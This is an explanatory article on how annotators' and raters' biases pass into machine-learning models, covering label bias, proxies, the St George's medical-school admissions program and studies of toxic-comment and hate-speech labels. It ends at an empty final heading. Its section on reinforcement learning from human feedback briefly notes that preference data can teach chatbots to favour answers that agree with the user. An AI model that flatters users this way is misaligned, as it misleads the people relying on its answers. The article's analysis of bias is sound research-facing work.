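# How Human Bias Passes into Training Data Through Labels and Feedback, and Whether Explanations Can Reveal It

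## How a trainer's judgment becomes a model's behaviour

In machine learning, a computer program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. People supply many of these examples when they mark scans as showing a tumour or no tumour, flag comments as abusive, score a chatbot's answers, or make recorded decisions about loans and university places. Anyone whose judgments teach a model in one of these ways is a trainer, whether or not they know it. Trainers pass on what they know, but they can also pass on false beliefs about women, foreigners or people from a certain part of town, and the ordinary training procedure does not separate knowledge from prejudice.

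To remedy this bias, researchers have proposed explanations, which show what a model's outputs, a dataset or a person's choices depend on. How much an explanation can reveal depends on how the bias entered the training data.

### Learning from labels and learning from feedback

In supervised learning, each training example pairs a description with an answer, called the label. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, use the example of a bank. The description x holds an applicant's income, credit history and so on; the label y is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". Training searches a large family of formulas for the one, f, that makes the fewest and smallest errors, commonly by minimising the sum of (f(x) − y)² over all the examples. Here y is whatever the trainer wrote down, so training penalises a formula as much for departing from a mistaken label as for departing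 from a correct one.

Some trainers are annotators, whom a developer asks to label items for a dataset. Others made decisions years earlier for another purpose, and a developer later reused the records. Hellström and colleagues call the first group's bias annotator bias and classify the second group's as historical bias. Historical labels can mislead even when the people who recorded them judged no one unfairly. An American healthcare algorithm used the cost of past treatment as its label for medical need. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm ranked healthier white patients ahead of them.

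Learning from feedback suits tasks for which nobody can write down the one right answer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines the main forms of feedback. A rating scores one piece of behaviour, say from 1 to 10. A comparison marks one of two pieces as better, or the two as tied. A correction improves an imperfect attempt, while a demonstration provides a good one from scratch. Comparisons are popular because developers assume that people find them easier than absolute scores. A harsh rater and a mild one can also agree on which of two answers is better, so comparisons remove some differences between raters, but not a bias that both raters share.

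The best-known use of comparisons is in training chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data, which record which of two responses a person chose, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, that tends to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. Finally, they adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. The rater's judgment thus reaches the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model. Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily into the final model. Developers would not think to mention some of these biases, such as a liking for answers that agree with the user, in the raters' instructions. Language models now supply part of this feedback, but their judgments may carry biases from their own trainers.

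### Slips, disagreements and prejudice

When a trainer marks a qualified applicant "reject", the dataset records the label but not the reason for it. The trainer may have been tired and clicked the wrong button. They may have decided, after some thought, that experience matters more than grades, and so disagree with colleagues about what "qualified" means. Or they may think less of people with foreign surnames.

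Good intentions do not prevent bias either. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) are less concerned about distracted or lazy annotators than about informed, well-meaning ones who consistently disagree. Some of that disagreement is harmless, as when a phrase has two defensible grammatical readings, but annotators who do not know how another ethnic group talks among friends may mark its banter as hate speech.

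Collecting several labels for each item can correct most random mistakes. If five annotators each err independently on a tenth of the items, their majority vote errs on fewer than one item in a hundred. Lasting differences between annotators are harder to interpret. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from survey research to separate them. In this model, a label reflects the shared interpretation of the item, the annotator's own settled interpretation where that differs, the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies (expertise, strictness, ideology) and temporary conditions such as fatigue.

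Few datasets allow anyone to estimate all of these. Chew and colleagues used one in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same four judged the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when an error meant a departure from the consensus answer. When it meant a label that its own annotator later rejected, the items hardly mattered, and nearly all the structured variation was between annotators. The figures are rough, because there were only four annotators and ambiguity was measured from the labels themselves, but they suggest that much of what looks like error is a person applying a stable standard. Similarly, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that over 30% of the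 examples in two public collections of preference data contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

The scheme has no separate term for prejudice. One annotator's prejudice falls under that person's standing tendencies, along with inexperience and strictness. A prejudice shared by all four annotators would become part of the consensus and be mistaken for the truth. Averaging does not remove this shared bias, because it creates no disagreement between annotators.

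*Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) gives an example of each situation. In the first, American crowd workers rated the truthfulness of politicians' statements. Republican voters gave Republican politicians higher marks than Democratic voters did, and the reverse held for Democratic politicians. Anyone who records the raters' politics can find this bias by comparing the two groups. In the second, annotators based in the United States described videos of people washing their hands, and their descriptions were more negative for videos from Africa than for those from Asia. Comparing annotators with one another would not have exposed a bias they shared. The researchers found it because they had chosen videos that varied in region and household income.

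### A worked example

Suppose a college receives 1,000 applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and 250 applicants in each group are qualified. A labeller accepts every qualified A, accepts 175 of the 250 qualified Bs (70%), and rejects every unqualified applicant. The labeller therefore accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B. The 75 qualified Bs who are rejected are the ones who live in the North district, as if the labeller's prejudice acted only when an address brought the group to mind.

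A model that exactly copies this labeller agrees with the labels in all 1,000 cases, a score of 100%. It is right about who is qualified in 92.5% of cases, and in the other 75 it rejects a qualified B.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define labels as biased when the probability that they match the quantity of interest differs between groups. In this example, the labels match the truth for 100% of group A and 85% of group B. Calculating those figures requires a column recording who was really qualified, which ordinary datasets lack. As Li and colleagues point out, nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. An analyst with only the labels would find acceptance rates of 50% and 35%, which an unbiased labeller would also produce if fewer Bs were qualified.

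The North district is in the example for a reason. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse a labeller who turns qualified Bs into rejections at random, with some fixed probability ν. Set ν at 30%. Among qualified Bs who look alike on paper, about 70% now carry an acceptance, and a yes/no model that minimises its errors will side with the majority and accept them all. None of the labeller's bias is passed on to the model's decisions. (A model that outputs a probability would still score qualified Bs at 0.7 and qualified As at 1, which matters if the college ranks applicants for limited places.)

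Training can amplify the labeller's bias when the record predicts the truth imperfectly. Let η be the share of cases in which even the best possible prediction from the record is wrong. Among Bs who look qualified, the share labelled as acceptances is then (1 − η)(1 − ν). Once that share falls below one half, the model matches the labels most often by rejecting all of them. If η and ν are both 30%, the share is 0.49, so a labeller who wrongly rejects 30% of qualified Bs produces a model that rejects every B. A trainer's bias can therefore disappear in training, pass through unchanged or grow, depending on how predictable the bias is and how noisy the task is.

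Blum and Stangl also prove that a fairness rule called equal opportunity can undo the damage of random rejections. The rule requires the model to accept the same share of deserving applicants in both groups. Their proof assumes that the groups are equally qualified and equally predictable, that the labels are not too noisy and that group A is large enough. The rule would change nothing in the applicant example, because the copying model accepts every A and every B labelled deserving and so already satisfies it. But the model accepts 100% of the truly deserving As and 70% of the truly deserving Bs. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes more generally that many popular fairness measures treat the labels in the test data as true.

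The college lacks an independent standard, a measure of the right answer that does not come from the labels under suspicion. Li and colleagues show what can happen without one. They took American census records, constructed a "true" label under which women and men did equally well, and trained a model on the original labels while an algorithm designed to promote fairness selected further examples. As data were added, the gap in accuracy between the sexes shrank when measured against the original labels but grew when measured against the constructed ones. Women had appeared to be the favoured group under the original labels, but were disfavoured under the constructed ones. Such standards are hard to obtain outside a simulation. A college can track how the students it admitted fare, but not how the 75 it rejected would have done.

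### Why deleting the group column fails

Removing the protected attribute, the trait on which decisions should not depend, and retraining the model fails to correct the bias when the data still contain a proxy, another input correlated with that attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data omit skin colour but include postcodes. It cites the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on "redundant encodings", computer researchers' term for group membership that happens to be contained in other data.

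How badly the repair fails depends on who else lives in the North district. The table shows the result for a yes/no model that minimises its errors on the labels.

| Inputs besides qualifications | Qualified As in North | Agreement with labels | Agreement with truth | Qualified applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group and district | any number | 100% | 92.5% | 75 Bs |
| District only | 0 | 100% | 92.5% | 75 Bs |
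| District only | 25 | 97.5% | 90% | 75 Bs, 25 As |
| District only | 100 | 92.5% | 100% | none |
| Neither | any number | 92.5% | 100% | none |

If only Bs live in the district, deleting the group column has no effect. If 25 qualified As also live there, the model can no longer tell the two groups apart, so it follows the majority of the labels and rejects the As along with the Bs. With 100 qualified As, most of the labels are acceptances, so the model accepts both groups and the bias disappears.

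Barocas and Selbst argued that removing redundant encodings reduces accuracy. In the last row, removing them lowers accuracy against the labels by 7.5 points but raises accuracy against the truth by 7.5 points compared with the copying model. The loss would be real if the district also carried genuine information about who was qualified.

Experiments on real data show the same pattern. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed positive labels to negative for members of a disadvantaged group, trained models without the group column, and tested them on records with the original labels. They measured the gap between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model found. When the models predicted high income from census records, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 after a fifth of the women's positive labels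 were flipped, and to 0.55 after all of them were. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, the gap between white and Black defendants was 0.17 with no flips and 0.15 with all of them. The remaining inputs predicted sex very well in the census data (0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but race only moderately in Compas (0.69). In Compas, the white defendants' results fell along with the Black defendants', much as in the third row of the table.

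Sharma, who works at a lending company, notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) that measures of average association can miss a proxy with one revealing value, and that one such value is enough for a flexible model to treat a subgroup differently. The North district is such a value. Sharma's test looks for any range of values in which group membership is unusually concentrated, and sets the cut-off by the strength of the evidence. A flat cut-off of 95% membership would require evidence of 19 to 1 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 to 1 for a group that makes up 3%. The test examines features one at a time, so it may miss combinations, such as a surname and a ZIP code that reveal little separately but a good deal together.

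### What an explanation displays, and to whom

The most direct explanation is a model simple enough to read. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows users the words it relies on to tell work messages from personal ones, with the weight of each, and lets them change the weights. In a readable admissions model, a developer or an auditor would find a large negative weight on the North district.

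Most current models are too complicated for their weights to be read directly, so people use feature attribution instead. It shows how much each part of an input counted towards one output, such as how much an applicant's job, salary and age each counted towards a loan decision. Its usual audience is loan officers, content moderators and the people they judge. A rejected B would learn from it that the address counted against the application. The explanation would not mention the applicant's group, and a reader who did not know who lives in the North district might find nothing wrong. Methods that approximate a model from the outside, after the fact, have a further problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that they cannot reliably certify that the model is fair, and that all of them inherently risk giving a biased model an innocent-looking explanation.

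Other explanations concern the data. Some show a developer, an annotator or a user the training examples behind an output, and that person might then notice that a series of well-qualified applicants from one district were rejected. Others describe the dataset in totals. Demartini and colleagues imagine a search engine that captions its results for "nurse". The caption reports that 870 of the first 1,000 pictures show women, and that official figures put the share of women in the profession at 89%. The official figure comes from outside the dataset and gives readers a basis for interpreting the search results. A caption reading "50% of A accepted, 35% of B" includes no outside figure for comparison.

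An explanation can also describe the trainer. A program can use one trainer's labels to infer the rule they seem to follow, such as "rejects qualified Bs from the North district", and show it to the trainer or to whoever manages the annotation.

### Noticing, deciding, relabelling, retraining

Studies of explanations define success differently. Some measure whether people notice the bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) had people inspect attributions from hate-speech models and found that certain kinds helped them detect biased predictions. Others measure whether people decide more fairly when shown an explanation, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does for parole judgments. Either result is possible without any change to the labels or the model's behaviour.

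In the college's case, an auditor might notice the weight on the North district and write a report that nobody acts on. An admissions officer might overrule the model and admit all 75 rejected Bs, which is fairer to those applicants. But the model will reject next year's Bs as before unless someone retrains it on the new decisions.

Changing the labels does not guarantee that the model will change either. Suppose only members of group B live in the North district, and the labeller, after seeing an explanation, reverses 30 of the 75 rejections there. The labels now accept 41% of group B, up from 35%. But 45 of the 75 applicants are still labelled as rejections, so if nothing else in the files distinguishes the other 30, a retrained yes/no model still rejects all 75. With 38 reversals, most of the 75 labels are acceptances, and the retrained model accepts all 75 applicants.

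## St George's Hospital Medical School: past admissions decisions as labels

In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London began using a computer program that imitated its staff for the first round of student selection. The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, investigated and reported in February 1988 that the school had discriminated by race and sex. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) discussed the findings in the British Medical Journal the following month. The labels were past admissions decisions, and investigators could read what the program had taken from them.

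### A program fitted by hand

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing the program in the 1970s. The assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and the school offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most of the selection took place before the interview. Franglen wanted to save the assessors' time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors by applying the same rules to every applicant.

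Legal scholars have described the program's construction in two ways. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) presents it as a system trained on earlier years' admission files, much as a developer would train a model now. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), which cites the Commission's report, says Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over a number of years, adjusted the program by hand to match them, and deliberately included negative weightings for "female" and "non-Caucasian". Lowry and Macpherson's account also fits manual adjustment, since they describe careful analysis followed by repeated modification.

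The selectors' decisions served as the labels. Franglen adjusted the program by hand until its output matched them, which is roughly what a training algorithm does when it changes weights. His working by hand matters more because it left evidence. When a programmer types in a penalty for being "non-Caucasian", somebody else can find that line in the code.

The national application form did not ask about race. Franglen's program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, then classed the person as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The program thus used two proxies to create a race column, which a developer today might think of deleting.

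In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants. Lowry and Macpherson report a 90–95% correlation between the two sets of grades, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the program and the assessors agreed 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different statistic. If the figure is a rate of agreement on who should be interviewed, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the assessors about 75% of the time. Neither statistic measures whether the assessors chose well. The school's administrators nonetheless took the match as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

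### Fifteen points for a name

The Commission found that a non-European name alone could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points and that being a woman worsened it by three points on average. IEEE Spectrum describes these points as subtracted from the score. But Joe Collier, the clinical pharmacologist at the school who exposed the program, remembers that high scores were bad, so the program must have added the points. *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes an applicant who scores 19 as a white man, low enough for an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined.

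As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A 1995 newspaper account applies the figure to a single year and to non-Caucasian candidates only. Sixty is 3% of the applicants, but it is equivalent to 12% of the roughly 500 people the school interviewed each year. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received offers. The true number was probably lower, because 60 is an upper figure and applicants close to the cut-off might have interviewed less well.

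Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system. Its match with the panel supports this claim but doesn't prove it. Disagreement on 5 to 10% of applicants would mean 100 to 200 people a year, more than the number thought to have been harmed. If the disagreements fell mainly on applicants with foreign names, the program could have been noticeably harsher or milder than the panel and still have passed Franglen's test. Checking this would have required a separate match rate for each group, but the published accounts give only the overall figure.

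The same arithmetic suggests that the school would have lost little by removing the penalties. Inviting 60 more people and dropping 60 others to keep the number of interviews fixed would have changed 120 decisions, or 6% of the total. At worst, agreement with the panel would have fallen from 95% to 89%.

### Who could have looked

Several people at St George's had the chance to find the penalties before 1986. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, some staff became uneasy about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and an internal review then noticed rules about names and places of birth. Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect. Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that the school said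 it did not know the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when the program was reviewed. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The Commission's criticism covers both possibilities: many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew failed to report it.

In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who worked with the program, raised the discrimination with his line manager. Collier quotes a confidential memo that records the reply that such "matters should be kept confidential", in case Collier, who was known for his interest in racial questions, heard of them. Collier had meanwhile noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed, and wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students. He received one answer, which did not address the question. The dean told him in a corridor that he would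 not understand the computer program.

In November 1986, Collier walked past an open door while Evans was processing applications and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, then as female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose from 19 to 37. When Franglen happened to come in and was told that the program was illegal, he answered that it used to be worse.

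Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, wrote to the Commission the next day. According to IEEE Spectrum, the two men acted on news of the internal review, but Collier's account is first-hand.

Collier tested the program without seeing its weights. He changed two inputs on one person's application, kept the rest the same, and compared the outputs. Anyone with access to the keyboard could have done this in the previous four years. His test proved that sex and apparent race together could decide whether an applicant got an interview, but because he changed both at once, it could not show how much each contributed to the 18-point difference. The Commission, by contrast, could describe how the program's rules classified people, which entries on the form they used, and how much each classification counted against them.

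### What the intake concealed

St George's looked like one of the better schools in a survey of 11 London medical schools that Burke and Collier had published earlier in 1986. The survey used the names of students sitting their final examinations in 1982, 1983 and 1984. Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, explains that they counted doubtful names as European and checked photographs where they could. At St George's, 12% of the students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. Gulliver reports that only the Royal Free had a higher share, at 14%. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it implied about the other schools.

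It is also weak evidence about the program. A medical degree took about five years, so students who sat their finals between 1982 and 1984 had mostly entered before 1980, when people still did the screening. The figures therefore compare the selectors at St George's with the selectors elsewhere, and cannot show what happened to the intake after the program took over.

Counting students would have been misleading even in later years, because late admissions made the school's totals look healthy. British universities fill their leftover places after the school examination results come out, through a process called clearing. Younge reports that 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants to St George's came through clearing, compared with 11% of the Caucasian entrants. He attributes the gap to candidates whom the program had marked down but who then got the grades and entered late. Clearing therefore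 repaired some of the damage for individuals. Some of these entrants may have applied elsewhere first, so the gap does not measure the program's errors. But the selectors did not control the examination results, which come closer to an independent standard than anything Franglen used in 1979.

A fairer check would have compared the share of minority students among entrants with their share among applicants. Nobody could calculate the share among applicants, because the application form had no question on racial origin. The Commission recommended adding one, and Lowry and Macpherson note the irony that protecting minority applicants requires identifying them.

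### Readable weights as evidence

Discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and IEEE Spectrum concludes that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that when a process involves an algorithm, it can offer forms of transparency for proving discrimination that are not otherwise available.

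Other medical schools are a useful comparison because their assessors' bias was not written into a program. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to the country's 28 medical schools. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, and an applicant's surname predicted the outcome better than their ethnic group did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names on forms. Finding this took a national cohort and a statistical analysis, which still could not show how much any particular applicant's name had counted against them. At St George's, Collier needed only one application and a few minutes to see how much sex and apparent race together could count against an applicant.

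So the lesson holds for proving discrimination, but it explains much less about how discrimination is detected. The penalties were in the program by 1979, the program did all the screening from 1982, and the Commission heard of it in December 1986. Until then, nobody who could see the program work had both thought the penalties wrong and been willing to go outside the school. Colleagues ostracised Collier afterwards and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. He did eventually receive one, but Burke never did. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that the benefits of algorithmic transparency "do not happen automatically" and depend on suitable requirements. The Commission's recommendations read like a first attempt at such requirements. Under these, everyone involved in selection would have to find out what a program contains, and no one person would have sole responsibility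 for any stage.

Reading the weights also doesn't settle what standard to judge them by. Franglen told the internal review that the rules came from past admissions, which was true. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* points out that it matters whether an algorithm is compared with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with hypothetical decisions in a world without discrimination. The program appeared to copy the panel's decisions faithfully, so a reviewer who accepted those decisions as the standard could see a penalty for a foreign name and take it as evidence that the program was accurate.

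People could learn something about the staff from the penalties. Replying to a reader of his account, Collier wrote that many public institutions had behaved this way, but that St George's was different because the part played by racist people had been quantified. However, the 15 points are Franglen's estimate of how the selectors behaved collectively, so they do not show which assessors marked down foreign names, or whether some never did.

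An auditor might learn less from reading a program built today. Franglen's had an explicit "non-Caucasian" category with a number attached, whereas a model trained directly on surnames and birthplaces could spread the same penalty over thousands of small, unlabelled weights. Collier's test would be less affected, but without an ethnicity field to switch, he would have to invent a new name and birthplace for the applicant and argue about whether the substitution was fair.

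### What happened to the program and the applicants

The Commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice on the school but decided against it. St George's cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people who might have been harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. Based on the Commission's upper figure, 240 people could have missed interviews over the four years when the program did all the screening. From 1990, the national admissions bodies recorded the ethnic origin of home applicants at the Commission's request, so that later investigators could compare applications with acceptances.

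After the report, the school scrapped the program rather than correcting it or refitting it to better decisions, and brought in new selection measures that satisfied the Commission. In 1995 the National Union of Students still believed that universities discriminated in admissions. Younge thought this unsurprising, given how closely the program had matched the traditional procedure. Without the program, any improvement in selection had to come from the people whose decisions it had copied.

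## Toxic-comment labels: who labels, and what annotators are told

St George's used decisions its selectors had already made, but a developer who commissions new labels can choose the annotators and write their instructions. Researchers have studied both choices most closely in content moderation. Websites receive far more comments than their staff can read, so developers train classifiers, models that sort items into categories, to pick out the abusive ones. The labels usually come from crowd workers, who earn a small sum per item through an online marketplace. The workers disagree about which comments are toxic, and no later event reveals who was right, so their opinions define the category.

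### Men's labels and women's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, asked whether a classifier picks up the norms of the people who labelled its data. They used 100,000 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles. Ten crowd workers had rated each comment on a five-step scale, from "very toxic" (very likely to make the reader leave the discussion) to "very healthy". Of the workers, 55.6% said they were men and 28.6% women. The researchers compared men with women mainly because the data allowed large, equal samples, and they say they draw no general conclusion about gender and offence.

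Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators agree perfectly, was 0.494 among the men and 0.468 among the women. Women's toxicity scores were also 0.043 lower on average. Neither gap looks like an accident of sampling, but both are small. Even if the scores ran only from 0 to 1, 0.043 would be about 4% of the scale. The alphas below 0.5 also mean that annotators disagreed a good deal within each group.

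To find out whether the difference carried over to a model, Binns and colleagues built 30 training sets from the comments that both men and women had rated. Ten sets used men's ratings, ten used women's and ten used a balanced mix. In each set, a comment's score was the average from ten raters drawn at random, with repeats allowed. They trained a simple classifier on each set, which added up weights for up to 10,000 single words and two-word phrases. They then tested the classifiers on unseen comments with men's, women's or mixed labels.

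The table gives the true positive rate, the share of comments labelled toxic that the classifier caught.

| Classifier | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's labels | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Trained on women's labels | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Switching between men's and women's labels changed the rate by 0.01 when the labels were used to train the classifier and by 0.04 when they were used to judge it. The classifiers trained on women's labels did very slightly better on both groups' labels. If the classifiers had absorbed their trainers' separate standards, each kind should have done better than the other on its own group's labels. Both kinds gave the most weight to largely the same terms, although the classifiers trained on men's labels tended to weight them somewhat more heavily.

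So a classifier can reproduce a difference between annotators only if something in the text predicts it. Similarly, the college's labeller passed on a bias that depended on an address but not one that was random. A slight leniency spread over thousands of comments gives a classifier little to learn from. If the women had objected to particular words that the men tolerated, even a word-counting classifier could have learned the difference. The comparison also cannot reveal a bias that men and women share.

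Noise may explain the lower scores on women's labels. With ten raters per comment and women making up under a third of the workers, a typical comment probably had about three female raters. Ten draws from three people still reflect only three opinions, so the women's averages would have been less steady and harder to predict. Binns and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that classifiers trained on mixed labels had a higher true positive rate on all three kinds of test labels.

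Both kinds of classifier had a lower true positive rate when judged by women's labels, which means they missed more toxic comments. They missed 57–58% by women's labels, compared with 53–54% by men's. They cleared harmless comments at similar rates whichever sex had labelled them. The paper therefore misinterprets these figures when it suggests that both kinds of classifier could be considered unfair to women because they produce more false positives by women's labels, flagging comments women did not find offensive.

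A site that flags too many comments should raise the score at which it removes them, while a site that misses too many should lower it. Binns and colleagues similarly say that the choice depends on whether an under-represented group leaves because of censorship or because of abuse. On their figures, women would have had more reason to complain about abuse that stayed up.

### A dialect that predicts the label

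In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied a difference that can be predicted from the text. Many Black Americans and some other people speak African American English, a dialect in which several everyday words sound like insults or swearing to outsiders. Perspective, a public toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, rated "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and the dialect's equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%.

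Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate-speech classifiers. In the smaller, of about 25,000 tweets, at least three crowd workers had labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the larger, of about 100,000, five workers had labeled each as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter did not record its users' race, so the researchers used software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.36 in the larger. Almost all the correlations remained when the researchers excluded tweets containing particular words, one word at a time. The exception was the correlation with "hateful", which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing one reclaimed slur.

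These correlations do not prove that the annotators were prejudiced. The people who built the smaller collection began with 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech, so the tweets they gathered in the dialect may have been ruder than most. Perspective's scores give this some support, since their correlation with the dialect was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two collections but only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets from a general archive. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of the norms of profane speech. Labels from people who speak the dialect would have come closer to an independent standard.

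The disparity passed into the models, whatever its cause. The researchers trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. Among tweets that the annotators had *not* labelled offensive, the first network marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second network marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

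These errors are measured against the annotators' own labels, so the networks flagged as offensive some tweets that the annotators had labelled inoffensive. This is probably because the labels were so lopsided. The first network matched the labels on 94.3% of the tweets in the dialect but got nearly half of the inoffensive ones wrong, which is possible only if the annotators had labelled at least 87% of the tweets in the dialect offensive. When so many are labelled offensive, "offensive" is the safest guess for a doubtful tweet. The college's model amplified its labeller's bias in much the same way when applicants' records were unreliable.

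The first network was more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English, where it was right 87.5% of the time. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Sap and colleagues then applied the networks to tweets from outside the two collections. In an archive of 56 million tweets, the first network gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in the dialect and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. In a second archive, survey participants had stated their own race, so it didn't have to be guessed from their words. The averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The narrower gap makes sense because dialect acts as a proxy for race here, and many Black authors write in the dialect only some of the time or not at all.

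Problems with a dialect can arise even without hostile or uninformed annotators. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work in which widely used language-identification programs were more likely to mistake African American English for something other than English. A program can make this error simply because it was trained on too little of the dialect, regardless of anyone's opinion of its speakers.

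### Telling annotators who is speaking

The best evidence about the annotators comes from an experiment in which Sap and colleagues kept the tweets the same and changed what annotators knew about them. Three groups of crowd workers, about three-quarters of them white, relabeled 1,351 tweets. A control group of 110 saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw the software's estimate of its dialect and were told to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. A third group of 81 saw the tweet with the author's likely race, such as "likely Black/African American". Five workers in each group judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

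The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Workers could also answer "maybe", which counted as half a "yes". Both kinds of information lowered the average for the first question from 0.55 to 0.44. For the second question, only information about race made a statistically reliable difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

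The labels therefore changed by a useful amount, but the reason is less clear. Besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and gave a reclaimed slur as an example. The group that saw authors' race also received sample answers, one of which marked a Black author's use of that slur as not toxic. Some workers may have learned something new about the dialect. Others may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want or, as Sap and colleagues suggest, tried not to appear prejudiced. A further group with the note about words but no information about individual tweets would have helped to separate these explanations.

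Extra context can also make labels worse. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues studied annotators who judged the political stance of tweets. With too little context the labels were noisy and uncertain, but a strong enough piece of context could outweigh everything else the annotator saw. Someone told that an author is probably Black might likewise rely on that information, barely read the tweet, and so excuse real abuse. Sap and colleagues' results for tweets in the dialect cannot rule this out, because the study had no separate standard for which of those tweets deserved the label. Gautam and Srinath add that the order of information can matter too, since annotators may give too much weight to whatever comes at a particular moment.

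The wording of the question affected the labels more than information about the tweets' authors did. In the control group, 42.5% of answers said that a tweet could offend anyone and 26.9% said that it offended the worker, a gap of 15.6 points. Information about dialect or race changed the answers to the first question by 9.4 and 12.4 points, respectively. A developer's choice between the two questions can therefore shift the labels substantially, apart from any effect of workers' prejudice.

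Sap and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on the new labels, so nobody knows whether the false alarms would have become rarer. If the developer takes a majority vote, a small shift in opinion might not change many labels, because at least three of the five workers must end up on the new side. The annotators also had information that a classifier normally lacks. An annotator who knows the author's likely race can accept a word from one person and reject it from another, but a classifier that receives only the text must either infer who the author is likely to be from the surrounding words or apply the same standard to everybody. A developer could add the dialect estimate as an input, but the system would then treat people differently according to their apparent race.

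### The attitudes behind the labels

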